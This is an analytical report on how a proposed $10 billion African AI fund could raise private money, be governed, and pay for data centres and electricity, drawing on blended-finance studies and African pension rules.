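The task force's joint report gives amounts but no mobilisation ratio, because it does not compare the private money with what the institutions themselves committed. The institutions mobilised a record $108.7 billion of private money in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, 24% more than the year before. In low-income countries alone, where the total is small enough for a few deals to change it considerably, it fell 36% to $6.6 billion. The 2023 total was a record for those countries, at $10.2 billion, according to the IFC's *Mobilization of Private Finance by MDBs and DFIs* (2025), a summary from the World Bank's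 private-sector arm.

The closest figures to Adesina's four-to-one ratio come from Convergence, which keeps a database of blended finance deals. In 2018 it studied 72 funds and found that each dollar of concessional money, meaning money on easier terms than the market offers, came with an average of $4 on commercial terms. In a later study of 340 deals, it found an average of $4.10. But the commercial money included market-rate loans and investments from development banks. In the 2018 sample, private investors supplied only $1.10 of each $4.

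The OECD used the same database to examine 140 funds from 2014 to 2023, including only those for which Convergence had at least 80% of the investment information. Structured funds in sub-Saharan Africa averaged $4.35 of commercial money per concessional dollar, the highest of any region. A narrower ratio, which apparently counts only private investors, averaged 2.55. For the region's flat funds, the two ratios were 1.53 and 0.37.

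ODI's studies show much lower ratios because they compare private money with everything the institutions committed, not just the concessional part. Attridge and Engen combined the project records of nine large institutions with OECD data on private money. From 2013 to 2015, the nine committed $64.2 billion and mobilised $47.9 billion in private money, or 75 cents per dollar committed. In low-income countries, the figure was 37 cents, and infrastructure had the lowest ratio of any sector there.

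Two years later, Attridge and Gouett repeated the exercise with more data and a somewhat different set of institutions. The overall ratio rose from 0.49 in 2013–2015 to 0.69 in 2018. Low-income countries now had the highest ratio of any income group, 0.87 for the whole period, and sub-Saharan Africa's ratio was among the highest of any region. Attridge and Gouett were surprised and warned that a few investments might explain the result.

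The table applies each ratio to $10 billion. For the Convergence figures, this assumes that the entire Fund is concessional.

| Source and sample | Outside money counted | Ratio | $10 billion would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, 340 deals | Public and private | 4.1 | $51 billion |
| Convergence, 72 funds | Private | 1.1 | $21 billion |
| OECD, structured funds in sub-Saharan Africa | Public and private | 4.35 | $53.5 billion |
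| OECD, structured funds in sub-Saharan Africa | Private, apparently | 2.55 | $35.5 billion |
| OECD, flat funds in sub-Saharan Africa | Private, apparently | 0.37 | $13.7 billion |
| Attridge and Engen, low-income countries | Private | 0.37 | $13.7 billion |
| Attridge and Gouett, low-income countries | Private | 0.87 | $18.7 billion |

### Why the ratios conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts classify public money. For each $1 of concessional money, Convergence's average fund from 2018 had $1.10 from private investors and $2.90 from public and charitable investors at market rates. Convergence's method divides the combined $4 by the $1, for a ratio of 4. If only private money counts, the ratio is 1.1. ODI's method adds the $2.90 to the concessional $1 and divides the private $1.10 by that $3.90 total, for a ratio of 0.28.

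Attridge and Engen found a similar spread in figures for the multilateral development banks in 2016. The banks themselves arranged $0.14 of private money for each dollar of their total commitments. The ratio rises to 1.5 when it includes the other private money in the same projects and counts only the commitments of the banks' private-sector arms.

The definition of "private" is also loose. The MDB Task Force on Mobilization counts some public bodies that manage their own finances as private, as well as sovereign wealth funds that invest mainly on a commercial basis. Under these rules, money from a Gulf state's investment fund could count as private finance toward Adesina's $50 billion.

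Another dispute is over how much of a deal one investor can take credit for. The task force separates direct mobilisation, where a bank can show that it actively brought an investor in, from indirect mobilisation, which is the rest of the private money in the project, including what the company behind it invests. If the Fund lent $10 million towards the Accra data centre and the developer put in $50 million that it already had, the $50 million would count as indirect mobilisation. The task force attributes indirect mobilisation to a "halo-effect" and concedes that the link is less concrete. Indirect mobilisation made up almost half of the 2024 total for low- and middle-income countries, and about two-thirds in low-income countries.

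When several banks invest in a project, the task force divides the credit in proportion to their commitments, and it considers the remaining double counting insignificant. Some institutions' own methods still raise questions. Attridge and Gouett describe an IFC programme in which insurers and other large investors supply money for a portfolio that copies the IFC's own loans. The IFC counts that money as mobilised, and also counts private investment in the projects this money funds. In other deals, the IFC insures its share of a loan with commercial insurers and then stops counting that share as its own commitment, which raises the ratio even if the borrower gets no extra money.

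The hardest problem is that some of the money would have come anyway. If a telecoms company had already decided to build a $100 million data centre in Johannesburg and the Fund supplied $10 million of it, the Fund could report a ratio of nine to one without changing anything. Attridge and Engen warn that a very high ratio may be a sign of this. Outsiders can rarely check whether the Fund's money was needed, because institutions almost never disclose how they judged that their money was necessary, according to the OECD's *Design blended finance to increase the mobilisation of commercial finance*.

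Managers who must meet a leverage ratio have a reason to choose the safest deals. The World Bank's *Beyond Leverage Ratios* argues for judging blended finance by its net benefit to society, after counting the cost to taxpayers, rather than by how much private money it attracts. By that standard, a Yoruba speech dataset could be a better use of the Fund's money than a data centre that attracted many investors, even if the dataset attracted none.

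### Whether four to one has a precedent in Africa

If money from other development banks counts, the average of 4.35 for structured funds in sub-Saharan Africa is slightly above what Adesina needs on the first reading of his target. In the sentence Odoh quoted, Adesina spoke of mobilising $50 billion but did not say the money had to be private. However, a development bank that lends to one of the Fund's projects may be moving money from another African project, in which case Africa gains less than the full amount.

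Attracting four dollars of private money for every dollar in the Fund would be well above the regional average of 2.55. The OECD found 58 structured funds in sub-Saharan Africa with combined capital of $7.3 billion, an average of about $126 million each. Adesina's Fund would be larger than all of them combined, even before other investors contributed. Its size would help attract large pension funds and insurers, which typically avoid funds smaller than $500 million. But size could also hurt, because a fund with $50 billion to invest would soon run out of the best projects and have to consider weaker ones.

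The record is less encouraging for infrastructure. Structured infrastructure funds worldwide averaged 2.26 on the broad measure and 1.21 on the narrow one. One of the best-established examples, the Emerging Africa and Asia Infrastructure Fund, has operated since 2002. It has $844 million of senior debt and $368 million of first-loss money, a ratio of 2.3 to one. The first-loss money comes mostly from European governments. The senior lenders include the insurer Allianz, but also the African Development Bank and the Dutch and German development banks. First-loss money makes up 30% of the total rather than 20%, even though the fund has a strong credit rating and more than two decades of results. With the same proportions, Adesina's $10 billion would support a total of about $33 billion, plus whatever the projects raised elsewhere.

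Funds have hardly any record of mobilising private money for technology. The OECD describes the amount they have mobilised for communications as marginal, and found little or no use of first-loss layers in that sector. This may be partly because telephone companies and data-centre operators in the larger markets can raise money without help.

Some evidence suggests that an anchor investor attracts others. Among blended deals above $100 million in Convergence's data, the average ratio was 5.10 where a development bank had invested at market rates and 2.54 where none had. However, Convergence counts the development bank's own investment as part of the money mobilised, which accounts for some of the gap. Development banks may also choose deals that were already attractive.

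A total of $20 billion to $35 billion therefore looks more realistic than $50 billion, assuming the Fund takes first losses and counts only private money. To exceed that range, it would need donors willing to lose most of $10 billion, and projects with dependable revenue, such as power stations and data centres with customers under contract. Many of those customers would pay in local currency, which would require a larger subsidy. In the IFC's blended projects from 2010 to 2020, the subsidy averaged 3.8% of project cost overall but 10.1% for projects with local-currency finance.

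Spending on laboratories, training and public datasets would make the target harder to reach because they earn little or nothing. If the Fund spent $2 billion on them and that spending attracted no outside money, each dollar of the remaining $8 billion would have to bring in $5 instead of $4.

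## Who could supply the money and who would control it

The Fund would need some investors who can afford to lose money and others who must earn a return for savers or taxpayers. Adesina names no investors in the available reports of the Abuja speech. He would probably start with the asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds he courted in his Dubai speech in February.

Adesina may soon ask the same funders to back a second fund. Three weeks after the Abuja speech, Appolos (2026), in *Adesina urges Tinubu to lead $50bn Africa space investment drive*, reported that Adesina had proposed a $5 billion Africa Space Future Fund to mobilise up to $50 billion over 10 to 15 years, and had urged President Tinubu to lead the effort. It is unclear whether the two $50 billion targets overlap. If they do not, Adesina is seeking $15 billion of initial capital and up to $100 billion in total.

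### How much African savings could move

The best-known estimate of Africa's own capital comes from the Africa Finance Corporation, an infrastructure investor majority-owned by African states. Its April press release, *Africa Strengthens Foundations to Lead Its Own Financing* (2026), put the continent's non-bank capital at more than $2 trillion. Adding commercial banks brings the total to about $4 trillion. *Africa's 'idle trillions' are already hard at work* (Simons, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, breaks down the Corporation's figures and explains why each pool is hard to redirect.

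| Holder | Assets in 2025 | Main limit on using them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | $2,100 billion | Depositors can ask for their money at any time |
| Pension funds | $613 billion | Trustees must be able to pay pensions for decades |
| Insurers | $441 billion | Claims can fall due at short notice |
| Central banks, excluding gold | $438 billion | Countries need the reserves to pay for imports |
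| Public development banks | $276 billion | The banks already use this money for development |
| Sovereign wealth funds | $164 billion | Governments often earmark it, or cannot sell the assets quickly |

The $2 trillion headline figure includes about $530 billion in central bank reserves, counting gold. No prudent central bank would put that money, about a quarter of the total, into data centres. Simons estimates that only about $300 billion of the $4 trillion could plausibly be redirected. Adesina's $10 billion would be about 3% of that, so there is enough money in principle.

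Much of the pension funds' money is already lent to governments, which spend it on salaries, schools and old debts. If a fund sells its treasury bonds to invest in a data centre, the state has to cut spending or find another lender, often a saver in the same country. Simons calculates that moving ten percentage points of the big pension systems' assets would free $30 billion on paper but add barely $16 billion of new money. At that rate, $10 billion from pension funds would add a little over $5 billion to investment in Africa.

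Samaila Zubairu, who runs the Africa Finance Corporation, said at the launch of the estimate that "the constraint is no longer capital—it is intermediation," meaning that Africa lacks the institutions to turn savings into long-term projects. Despite the dispute over "idle" money, he and Simons both want more guarantees and better-prepared projects. They disagree on whether savers are making a mistake, and Simons thinks they are not. When he applied a standard portfolio model to African conditions, it put 85% of a pension fund's money in government bonds and under 3% in infrastructure, because most infrastructure depends for its revenue on the same state that issues the bonds and so adds little diversification.

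A data centre could be a partial exception because it can earn revenue from banks and telephone companies, whereas a power station that sells only to a state utility fails when the state stops paying. The data centre would still rely on the national grid and currency.

South Africa is the largest potential source, with about 70% of the continent's pension assets. But its biggest pension fund is already heavily exposed to Eskom, the troubled state power company, and is raising the percentage of its assets it can invest abroad. A fund with assets in Kenya and Egypt would diversify its holdings somewhat, but American stocks would also do that and can be sold in a day.

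### Nigeria's pension rules

Nigerian pension funds held N31.8 trillion in August 2026, or about $23 billion at N1,360 to the dollar. Of this, N17.8 trillion (56%) was in government securities and N6.32 trillion was in shares, according to a This Day report on allAfrica. Simons puts government securities at 77% in April, but he seems to have included shares. Another This Day report on allAfrica gave N23.87 trillion for shares and government securities together that month, about three-quarters of the funds' assets.

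The regulator, the National Pension Commission (PenCom), has tried to reduce this dependence on government debt. In September 2025 it cut the ceiling on federal securities from 70% to 50% of a portfolio and raised the ceiling on infrastructure funds from 5% to 20%, according to Nairametrics (2025). The ceiling on private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies outside the stock market, rose from 5% to 10% or 15%, depending on the type of pension fund. Nairametrics (2026) noted that private equity funds also had to meet 12 criteria.

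If the 20% ceiling applied to all their assets, Nigerian pension funds could put about $4.7 billion into infrastructure funds, but they found little to buy. Five months later, PenCom's *Addendum to the Revised Regulations on Investment of Pension Fund Assets* (2026) acknowledged that a shortage of qualifying alternative assets had left the funds with excess cash. PenCom responded by letting them buy more ordinary shares, for instance by raising the limit from 25% to 33% in one of the main fund types. Francis and Emejo's *PenCom Broadens Investment Window for PFAs Amid Limited Domestic Options, Operational Constraints* (2026) reported that PenCom cited the shortage of good investments again in July. Africa Finance Corporation's *State of Africa's Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the continent, with regulators relaxing limits and pension funds hardly using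 the extra room.

The pension industry's first joint effort is small. *N241bn pension fund committed to infrastructure development* (Uche, 2026) reported in September that a consortium of Nigerian pension funds had committed N241 billion, about $177 million, and hoped to reach N300 billion. The consortium plans to invest the first of the money by the middle of 2027. The commitment equals 0.8% of the funds' assets and covers all kinds of infrastructure. If all of Africa's pension funds committed the same share and gave a tenth of that money to Adesina's Fund, the Fund would receive less than $500 million.

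Part of the reason is that government debt pays well. Nigerian treasury bills yield about 16%, and in October the government sold 15-year bonds at 17.19%, according to a news item carried with ThisDay's *Building Africa’s Innovation Infrastructure* (2026). Inflation was 15.39% in August, so the real return is small. But bondholders can sell before maturity, while shareholders in a half-built data centre usually cannot sell. To compete, the Fund would probably have to promise well over 20% a year in naira.

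Nigerian rules also favour Nigerian projects. Infrastructure funds that take pension money must be worth at least N20 billion and invest at least half of their money in projects in Nigeria, according to TV360 Nigeria's *PenCom Mandates Minimum 50% Investment of Infrastructure Funds in Nigerian Projects*. The previous minimum share was 60% (Munir, 2025). A fund that spread its money across Africa would not qualify unless it created a separate Nigerian compartment.

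### The appeal to keep capital in Africa

On 24 September 2026, the Nigerian industrialist Aliko Dangote told a business forum in New York that Africa could not match Asia's industrial rise while its money flowed into foreign banks and markets, according to the organiser's press release, *Dangote Calls on Africa to Keep its Capital at Home* (allAfrica, 2026). Benedict Oramah, then president of the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), made a similar complaint in 2025. Sovereign Wealth Africa reported that he pointed to more than $700 billion belonging to African sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and the diaspora, much of it in Western markets.

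The complaint fits sovereign wealth funds and South African pension funds better than Nigerian pension funds, which keep most of their money in Nigerian bonds and shares. Keeping capital at home would not necessarily help a continental fund either, because a data centre in Nairobi is a foreign investment for a trustee in Lagos. Dangote also had his own interest, since he was promoting new refining capacity and wider public ownership, both of which could compete with the Fund for the same savings.

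Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's oil revenue or other surpluses, have more freedom than pension funds because they don't have to pay monthly pensions. Those that support the budget when commodity prices fall need assets they can sell quickly, but others can wait decades for a return. At a forum in Abuja in June 2025, African sovereign funds set out to mobilise $50 billion for development, allAfrica reported. Adesina later announced a target no larger than theirs. If they put 2% of their $164 billion into the Fund, it would receive $3.3 billion.

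### What happens when the currency falls

African savings have an important advantage over foreign money because African savers need naira, shillings or rand. Suppose a data centre in Lagos earns N13.6 billion a year, worth $10 million at N1,360 to the dollar. After running costs of $3 million, the owner has $7 million left and must pay foreign lenders $6 million of it.

The naira then loses 30% of its dollar value, so each dollar costs 43% more naira. The same revenue is now worth $7 million and the running costs $2.1 million, so the owner has $4.9 million left and cannot make the $6 million payment. The owner would have to raise prices by about 16% to cover the gap. The shortfall would be larger if some running costs, such as replacement chips, were also in dollars.

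Somebody has to bear the currency risk. The owner could charge customers in dollars, but then a Nigerian hospital with income in naira would bear it. The Fund could lend in naira and accept the loss, but a loan worth $50 million would be worth only $35 million at repayment if the naira fell 30% against the dollar. A Nigerian pension fund could lend in naira without taking any currency risk, because it pays its pensions in naira, but it would want more than the 17% it can earn by lending to the government. The owner would still need dollars at the start to buy the chips.

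PenCom now also lets ordinary pension funds hold some investments in foreign currency, an option it previously reserved for single-employer schemes, according to allAfrica. A dollar-based Fund could appeal to savers who fear a weaker naira, but their money would expose the data centre to currency risk again.

### African governments and development banks

Governments are well suited to supply first-loss capital because they do not need a commercial return. If 54 governments divided $2 billion of it equally, each would pay $37 million. Egypt could manage that, but it would be a large sum for Guinea-Bissau. Many governments also have little money to spare. Kenya's debt payments took 71% of its ordinary revenue in 2024–25, according to Simons. African governments' bond sales to foreign investors fell from more than $29 billion in 2018 to between $4 billion and $6 billion a year in 2022 and 2023.

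African development banks have the staff and the borrowing power, but they need to protect the credit ratings that let them borrow cheaply. They could lend heavily alongside the Fund but would be reluctant to take much of its first loss.

- The African Development Bank is already busy with its own AI 10 Billion Initiative. The bank and its partners launched it in February 2026, and a UN delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in October to start putting it into practice, according to the UN Development Programme. The bank might see Adesina's Fund as a rival or fold it into its own plan.
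- Afreximbank reported shareholders' funds of $7.2 billion at the end of 2024, so a $10 billion fund would exceed its entire capital. Oramah offered in 2025 to help sovereign wealth funds set up project-preparation facilities, which would suit the Fund's early work.
- The Africa Finance Corporation has invested more than $19 billion in 36 countries since 2007, including in telecommunications. It needs commercial returns, and wants more investment in fibre networks and data centres.

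### Foreign money

Foreign development finance institutions have the most experience of this kind of investment, but their technology commitments are modest. The European Investment Bank recently committed €40 million to African technology (allAfrica, *Africa Has the Technology to Achieve Food Security*, 2026), and filling the Fund would take roughly 200 commitments of that size. These institutions can accept a lower return than a commercial bank but must usually preserve their capital, so the money to absorb first losses has to come from shrinking aid budgets. Aid to Africa fell from $83.8 billion in 2020 to $73.5 billion in 2023, and worldwide aid fell 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record.

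Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage trillions of dollars and could supply the whole $10 billion. The United Arab Emirates has pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa. Gulf investors generally want a commercial return, and some also want business for companies at home, such as G42, Microsoft's partner in a planned Kenyan campus. A Gulf state would therefore have good reason to fund its own projects, where it chooses the builder, rather than take a minority share in a pooled fund.

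Technology companies could also afford the Fund but have the same preference, because they mostly want future customers in Africa for their own cloud services and models. Their smaller grants can still achieve a lot. The start-up Signverse used $2 million from Google to build the largest publicly documented dataset for an African sign language.

Foundations can make grants, which suit datasets, training and public research. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to African health clinics, starting in Rwanda. Few foundations could put hundreds of millions of dollars into a single fund, and most choose their causes carefully. They are therefore more likely to pay for a health or language programme within the Fund than for the Fund as a whole.

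A plausible first round would combine a few African governments, one or two development banks and a Gulf investor, with pension funds joining later. That would probably raise a few billion dollars at most. The Gulf investor might provide the largest share, which would make the rules on control more important.

### Three ways to organise the Fund

**A facility inside a development bank** would be quickest to start. The African Development Bank, for example, could open a separate account with its own purpose and use the bank's existing staff, purchasing rules and legal protections. The bank's board would approve the terms. The 27 non-African countries among the bank's 81 members hold about 40% of the votes. Pension funds could invest alongside such a facility but could not normally own part of it.

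**A separate company** would let governments and investors own shares, as the Africa Finance Corporation does. According to Bizcommunity (2026), 48 African states hold 64% of the corporation's shares, and the other owners include the African Development Bank, Turkey's Eximbank and African pension funds. It has invested about $1 billion a year on average. Adesina's fund would have to match that rate to invest $10 billion over a decade, and the $50 billion effort would require five times that rate.

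**A privately managed fund** would give most decisions to a professional manager under a contract. Investors usually commit money for about ten years and cannot choose individual projects. A typical 2% annual fee on $10 billion would be $200 million a year. To protect pension savers, Nigeria's securities regulator, SEC Nigeria, requires the manager of a private equity fund that seeks pension money to own 3% of the fund, or 1% if a sovereign wealth fund or multilateral development institution also invests. For a $10 billion fund, the manager would have to invest $300 million or $100 million of its own money, and few African managers have either amount.

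### Africa50 as a precedent

Adesina has already helped run a company of this type. While president of the African Development Bank, a post he took up in September 2015, he chaired the board of Africa50, an infrastructure investor in Casablanca. The bank and African governments created Africa50 as a separate company to prepare projects and invest in them for profit. At its founding shareholders' meeting in July 2015, 20 governments and the bank subscribed $830 million, a twelfth of what Adesina now wants for AI and frontier technology. Africa50's medium-term target was $3 billion.

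Africa50 later bought stakes in solar plants at Benban in Egypt, the Nachtigal hydroelectric dam in Cameroon and the data-centre company PAIX. These investments show that governments can jointly own a company that makes commercial deals. They are little evidence of whether such a company could choose AI start-ups or university laboratories, which have no long-term power contract to reassure investors.

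Africa50 later set up a managed fund alongside the company to attract pension funds and other institutions. In December 2023 it announced initial commitments of $222.5 million toward a target of $500 million, with African institutions among the main investors. Adesina's Fund could use the same structure, with governments owning a company that takes the greater risks and savers investing in a safer fund beside it.

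The arrangement also has conflicts of interest. The African Development Bank owns shares in Africa50 and has lent to Nachtigal, in which Africa50 is a shareholder. If a project like this runs short of cash, the lender wants to be repaid first, while the shareholders may want to spend the money on repairs.

### Who decides where the money goes

Each legal form gives different people the advantage.

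| | Facility inside a bank | Company with state and private owners | Privately managed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division among countries | The board tends to want a wide spread | Governments that bought shares expect projects | The manager tends to favour the largest markets |
| Political pressure | Reaches staff through member governments | Strongest, unless independent directors approve deals | Weakest, though projects still need permits |
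| Conflicts of interest | The bank may lend to projects that the facility subsidises | A state may be owner, regulator and customer | The manager earns fees on size and may run rival funds |
| Foreign influence | Depends on votes in the bank | Depends on shares and vetoes | Depends on the contract; large investors can bargain for better terms |

The first serious argument would probably be over how to divide the money among countries. If the Fund followed the current distribution of venture capital, about 84% of its money, or $8.4 billion, would go to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, leaving an average of $32 million for each of the other 50 countries. Equal shares would give every country $185 million, and many would spend it on data centres without enough customers. It might work better to cap each country's share at 15%, reserve $2 billion for the poorest countries, and count shared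 regional facilities towards several countries' totals.

Even a sensible rule for allocating projects will disappoint some owners. The Africa Finance Corporation has 48 member countries and has invested in 36, so at least 12 members have not received a project. The Fund's founders would do better to agree on the rule before governments pay in, since a finance minister who has already paid $37 million will find it hard to tell parliament that the data centre went to a neighbouring country.

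A 15% cap would also conflict with Nigeria's rule that a pension-backed infrastructure fund must invest at least half its money in the country. A Nigerian compartment would solve this. If local pension funds put $200 million into it, at least $100 million would go to Nigerian projects, and the cap would apply only to the rest of the Fund.

PenCom's rules on conflicts of interest are a useful model for the Fund. Francis and Emejo report that when a pension fund invests in the parent company of the custodian that holds its assets, it must record the relationship in a register, have its risk and compliance staff check the deal, and exclude any official with ties to both sides. It must also report its holdings every quarter. The Fund would need similar rules for a director who owns a data-centre company, or a minister whose government wants a project. The rules should also cover Adesina, because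 if he ran both the Fund and the Global Africa Investment Summit, he could be buying assets for the Fund that he had presented to investors for the Summit.

Foreign investors can have influence with a minority stake. Under Nigerian and English company law, major changes need 75% of the votes cast, so outside owners with 36% could block them if they voted together. A Gulf investor might make its money conditional on hiring a particular builder, and a technology company might offer cheap computing that works only with its own cloud. The Fund could accept their money and still limit this influence by publishing the contracts and barring investors from voting on purchases from their own companies or affiliates.

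Founding a new company would take years of negotiation over shares, votes and headquarters. The Fund could start faster as a compartment within Africa50 or the Africa Finance Corporation, which already have owners, staff and track records. That institution's shareholders would then set the terms, and Adesina, who no longer runs the African Development Bank, a shareholder in both, might have little say over his proposal.

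## What the money could buy in computing and electricity

Compute would probably be the Fund's largest expense. If the Fund spent all $10 billion on AI data centres at 2026 prices, it could open about 260 MW of capacity. If the money also had to cover replacing the chips once within ten years, it would buy less than 160 MW. Either amount would be large for Africa, where active data centres of all kinds total about 360 MW, but small compared with what the leading AI companies are building.

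### What an AI data centre costs

The chips in an AI data centre are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Each chip sits in a server with ordinary processors and memory, and fast cables and switches link the servers so thousands of chips can work on one job. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs chillers or cooling towers. It also needs a substation, diesel generators for when the grid fails, and fibre-optic lines to its customers.

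The research group Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits. Its *Methodology*, current to December 2026, gives the following costs per megawatt of IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment.

| Component | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 million |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment, land and utility works | $12 million |
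| Total | $38 million |

A site draws more power than its computers use, because of cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes 20% more at peak for the largest cloud companies and 40% more for others. The cost per megawatt of total site power is therefore lower, typically $30 million. Announcements are hard to compare because "100 MW data centre" can refer to the power used by the computers or by the whole site.

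These are American prices, but equipment and construction prices in Africa are similar. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that computing equipment costs about the same everywhere. The consultancy Turner & Townsend puts construction without computers at $9.50 per watt ($9.5 million per megawatt) in Charlotte, North Carolina, and at $9.74 in Nairobi to $10.50 in Lagos, the lowest and highest of its figures for African cities. However, an African developer would pay more for finance and might have to build its own power supply.

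### How many megawatts $10 billion buys

At a rounded price of $40 million per megawatt, $10 billion buys 250 MW. The table shows how this capacity changes with the price and the costs included in it. The 20% African premium is an assumption that allows for transport, finance and smaller orders.

| Costs covered | Price per megawatt | Capacity for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative round price | $40 million | 250 MW |
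| Building and equipment, at Epoch AI's price | $38 million | 263 MW |
| The same, with a 20% African premium | $45.6 million | 219 MW |
| Building and two sets of computing equipment | $64 million | 156 MW |
| All ownership costs for ten years | $85 million | 118 MW |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher price of $44 million per megawatt, but counted only the power used by the servers. Other IT equipment adds about 14% to the power, and including it brings the older estimate close to the same $38 million.

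Roughly 125,000 chips could run on 250 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 MW in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, and about $76,000 per chip including its share of the building's cost.

Chips become obsolete long before the building does. If they last five years, a site needs a second set within the decade. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so the second set would also cost about $26 million per megawatt, though it would perform far more computation. To pay for both sets, the Fund would have to open 156 MW instead of 263 MW and reserve about $4 billion for the replacement.

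The last row of the table uses a separate Epoch AI model, which estimates the yearly cost of owning a large American site at $8.5 million per megawatt, including equipment, power, staff, repairs, taxes and a return on the capital. The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years, the cost rises to about $13 million a year, and $10 billion would support only 77 MW for a decade. If they last seven years, the cost falls to $7 million, and the same money would support 143 MW.

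A data centre that sells its computing can pay for new chips out of revenue, but the founders of one that gives computing away to universities need the replacement money from the start. One argument for buying slowly is that if the Fund collected $1 billion and added about 26 MW each year, it would always have some recent chips, although researchers would wait years for a large machine.

### How much electricity it would use

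At 80% load, 250 MW of data centre capacity uses about 1.75 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (250 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). Cooling and electrical losses raise this to between 2.1 and 2.5 terawatt-hours if the 250 MW counts only the IT equipment.

Kenya's demand peaks at about 2,400 MW, according to an official quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), a report from Rwanda's New Times. Even at that level every hour of the year, Kenya would consume 21 terawatt-hours, so the data centres' 1.75 terawatt-hours is at least 8% of the country's consumption. Rwanda has 406 MW of generating capacity, and the data centres would need about half of what those plants could produce at full capacity. No single country would have to host them all. Ten sites of 25 MW would be much easier to connect, and each would add about 1% to a peak the size of Kenya's.

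The price of power matters little. At the American industrial average of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.75 terawatt-hours costs $146 million a year, about 7% of the $2.1 billion it would cost to own 250 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW American site and found that doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million over the site's life, while opening a year late would cost $543 million. A dependable connection by a known date is therefore worth more to the Fund than a cheap tariff.

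Reliable grid connections are scarce in much of Africa. Diesel generators can cover a blackout, but running them for several hours a day is expensive and dirty. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, suggests putting small modular data centres beside geothermal or solar plants instead of waiting ten years for a better grid.

An electricity deal for a data centre could help the data centre without helping anyone else. Awonusi (2026) warns in *The grid inside the grid* that the deals behind Africa's AI factories may create reliable private power supplies inside struggling public systems. The Fund could reduce that risk by financing a site only if its developer adds more generation than the computers need and sells the rest to the public grid. That would raise the cost per megawatt, and it would work only where the grid can carry the surplus.

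### The Fund beside the leading AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). The $10 billion Fund that Adesina proposed the next day equals just over 1% of that sum. Anthropic's commitments run over several years and some may change, but they would still far exceed the Fund.

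The whole $50 billion effort would not close the gap either. If all of it went to data centres, it would buy about 1.3 GW of IT power, roughly the capacity of one very large American campus. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026, and forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would cost more than $100 billion when complete. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continued during two years of construction, the record would rise about elevenfold before an African site opened.

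The Fund therefore cannot bring Africa into frontier model development by building data centres, but the centres could still greatly help African researchers and public services. At $76,000 per chip, a centre with 2,000 chips costs about $150 million. Ten of them, shared among neighbouring countries, would cost $1.5 billion and leave $8.5 billion for other uses.

### Cassava's AI data centres

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, already runs a centre of about that size. The company announced an "AI factory", a data centre designed for AI, in South Africa in March 2026. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reported in November that the Cape Town site has 2,000 GPUs. Boyd Chislett, an executive at Cassava's South African business, called this insufficient and said the continent needs more than 100 MW to run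 40,000 GPUs. At that ratio, the Cape Town chips would need about 5 MW.

The company's announced plan is much larger. *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026), a New Zimbabwe report, describes a plan for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five countries for $720 million. That is $60,000 per chip, somewhat below the estimate based on Epoch AI's prices, perhaps because Cassava already owns data centres that can house some of the chips. A sixth of the chips are planned for Cape Town.

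Cassava launched next in Egypt, in September, with Vodafone Egypt. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a service that rents Nvidia GPUs to government bodies and businesses. The number of chips there is unreported. Cassava is also working with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric on a $1 billion data-centre project.

The Cape Town site is already running at full capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popa's (2026) *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. This is the best available sign that Africans will pay for local AI computing, but it comes from 2,000 chips in the continent's richest large market. The reports do not name the customers or give the length of their contracts. Some of the chips may serve Cassava's own products. In October the company began hosting Nvidia's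 Nemotron models for customers, according to its press release, *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

Popa also cites Bloomberg's report that Cassava is seeking as much as $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, mostly for GPUs. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the talks might not produce a deal, and Cassava declined to comment. At Epoch AI's price for servers and networking, $1 billion would buy at most 19,000 chips.

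If private investors supply the money, a development fund has little reason to subsidise Cassava in Cape Town. If they refuse even though the data centre is full, the Fund could offer a loan or take some of the first loss, particularly for sites outside South Africa and Egypt.

### The stalled Microsoft–G42 project in Kenya

The Kenyan project has no operating capacity. President William Ruto announced it during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42 promised $1 billion for a data centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi, that would run on geothermal power and sell Microsoft's Azure cloud service to governments and businesses. It was due to open in May 2026. Semafor reported in September 2025 that the project had stalled and that the developers had not broken ground. In May 2026, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft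 data center* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to go ahead.

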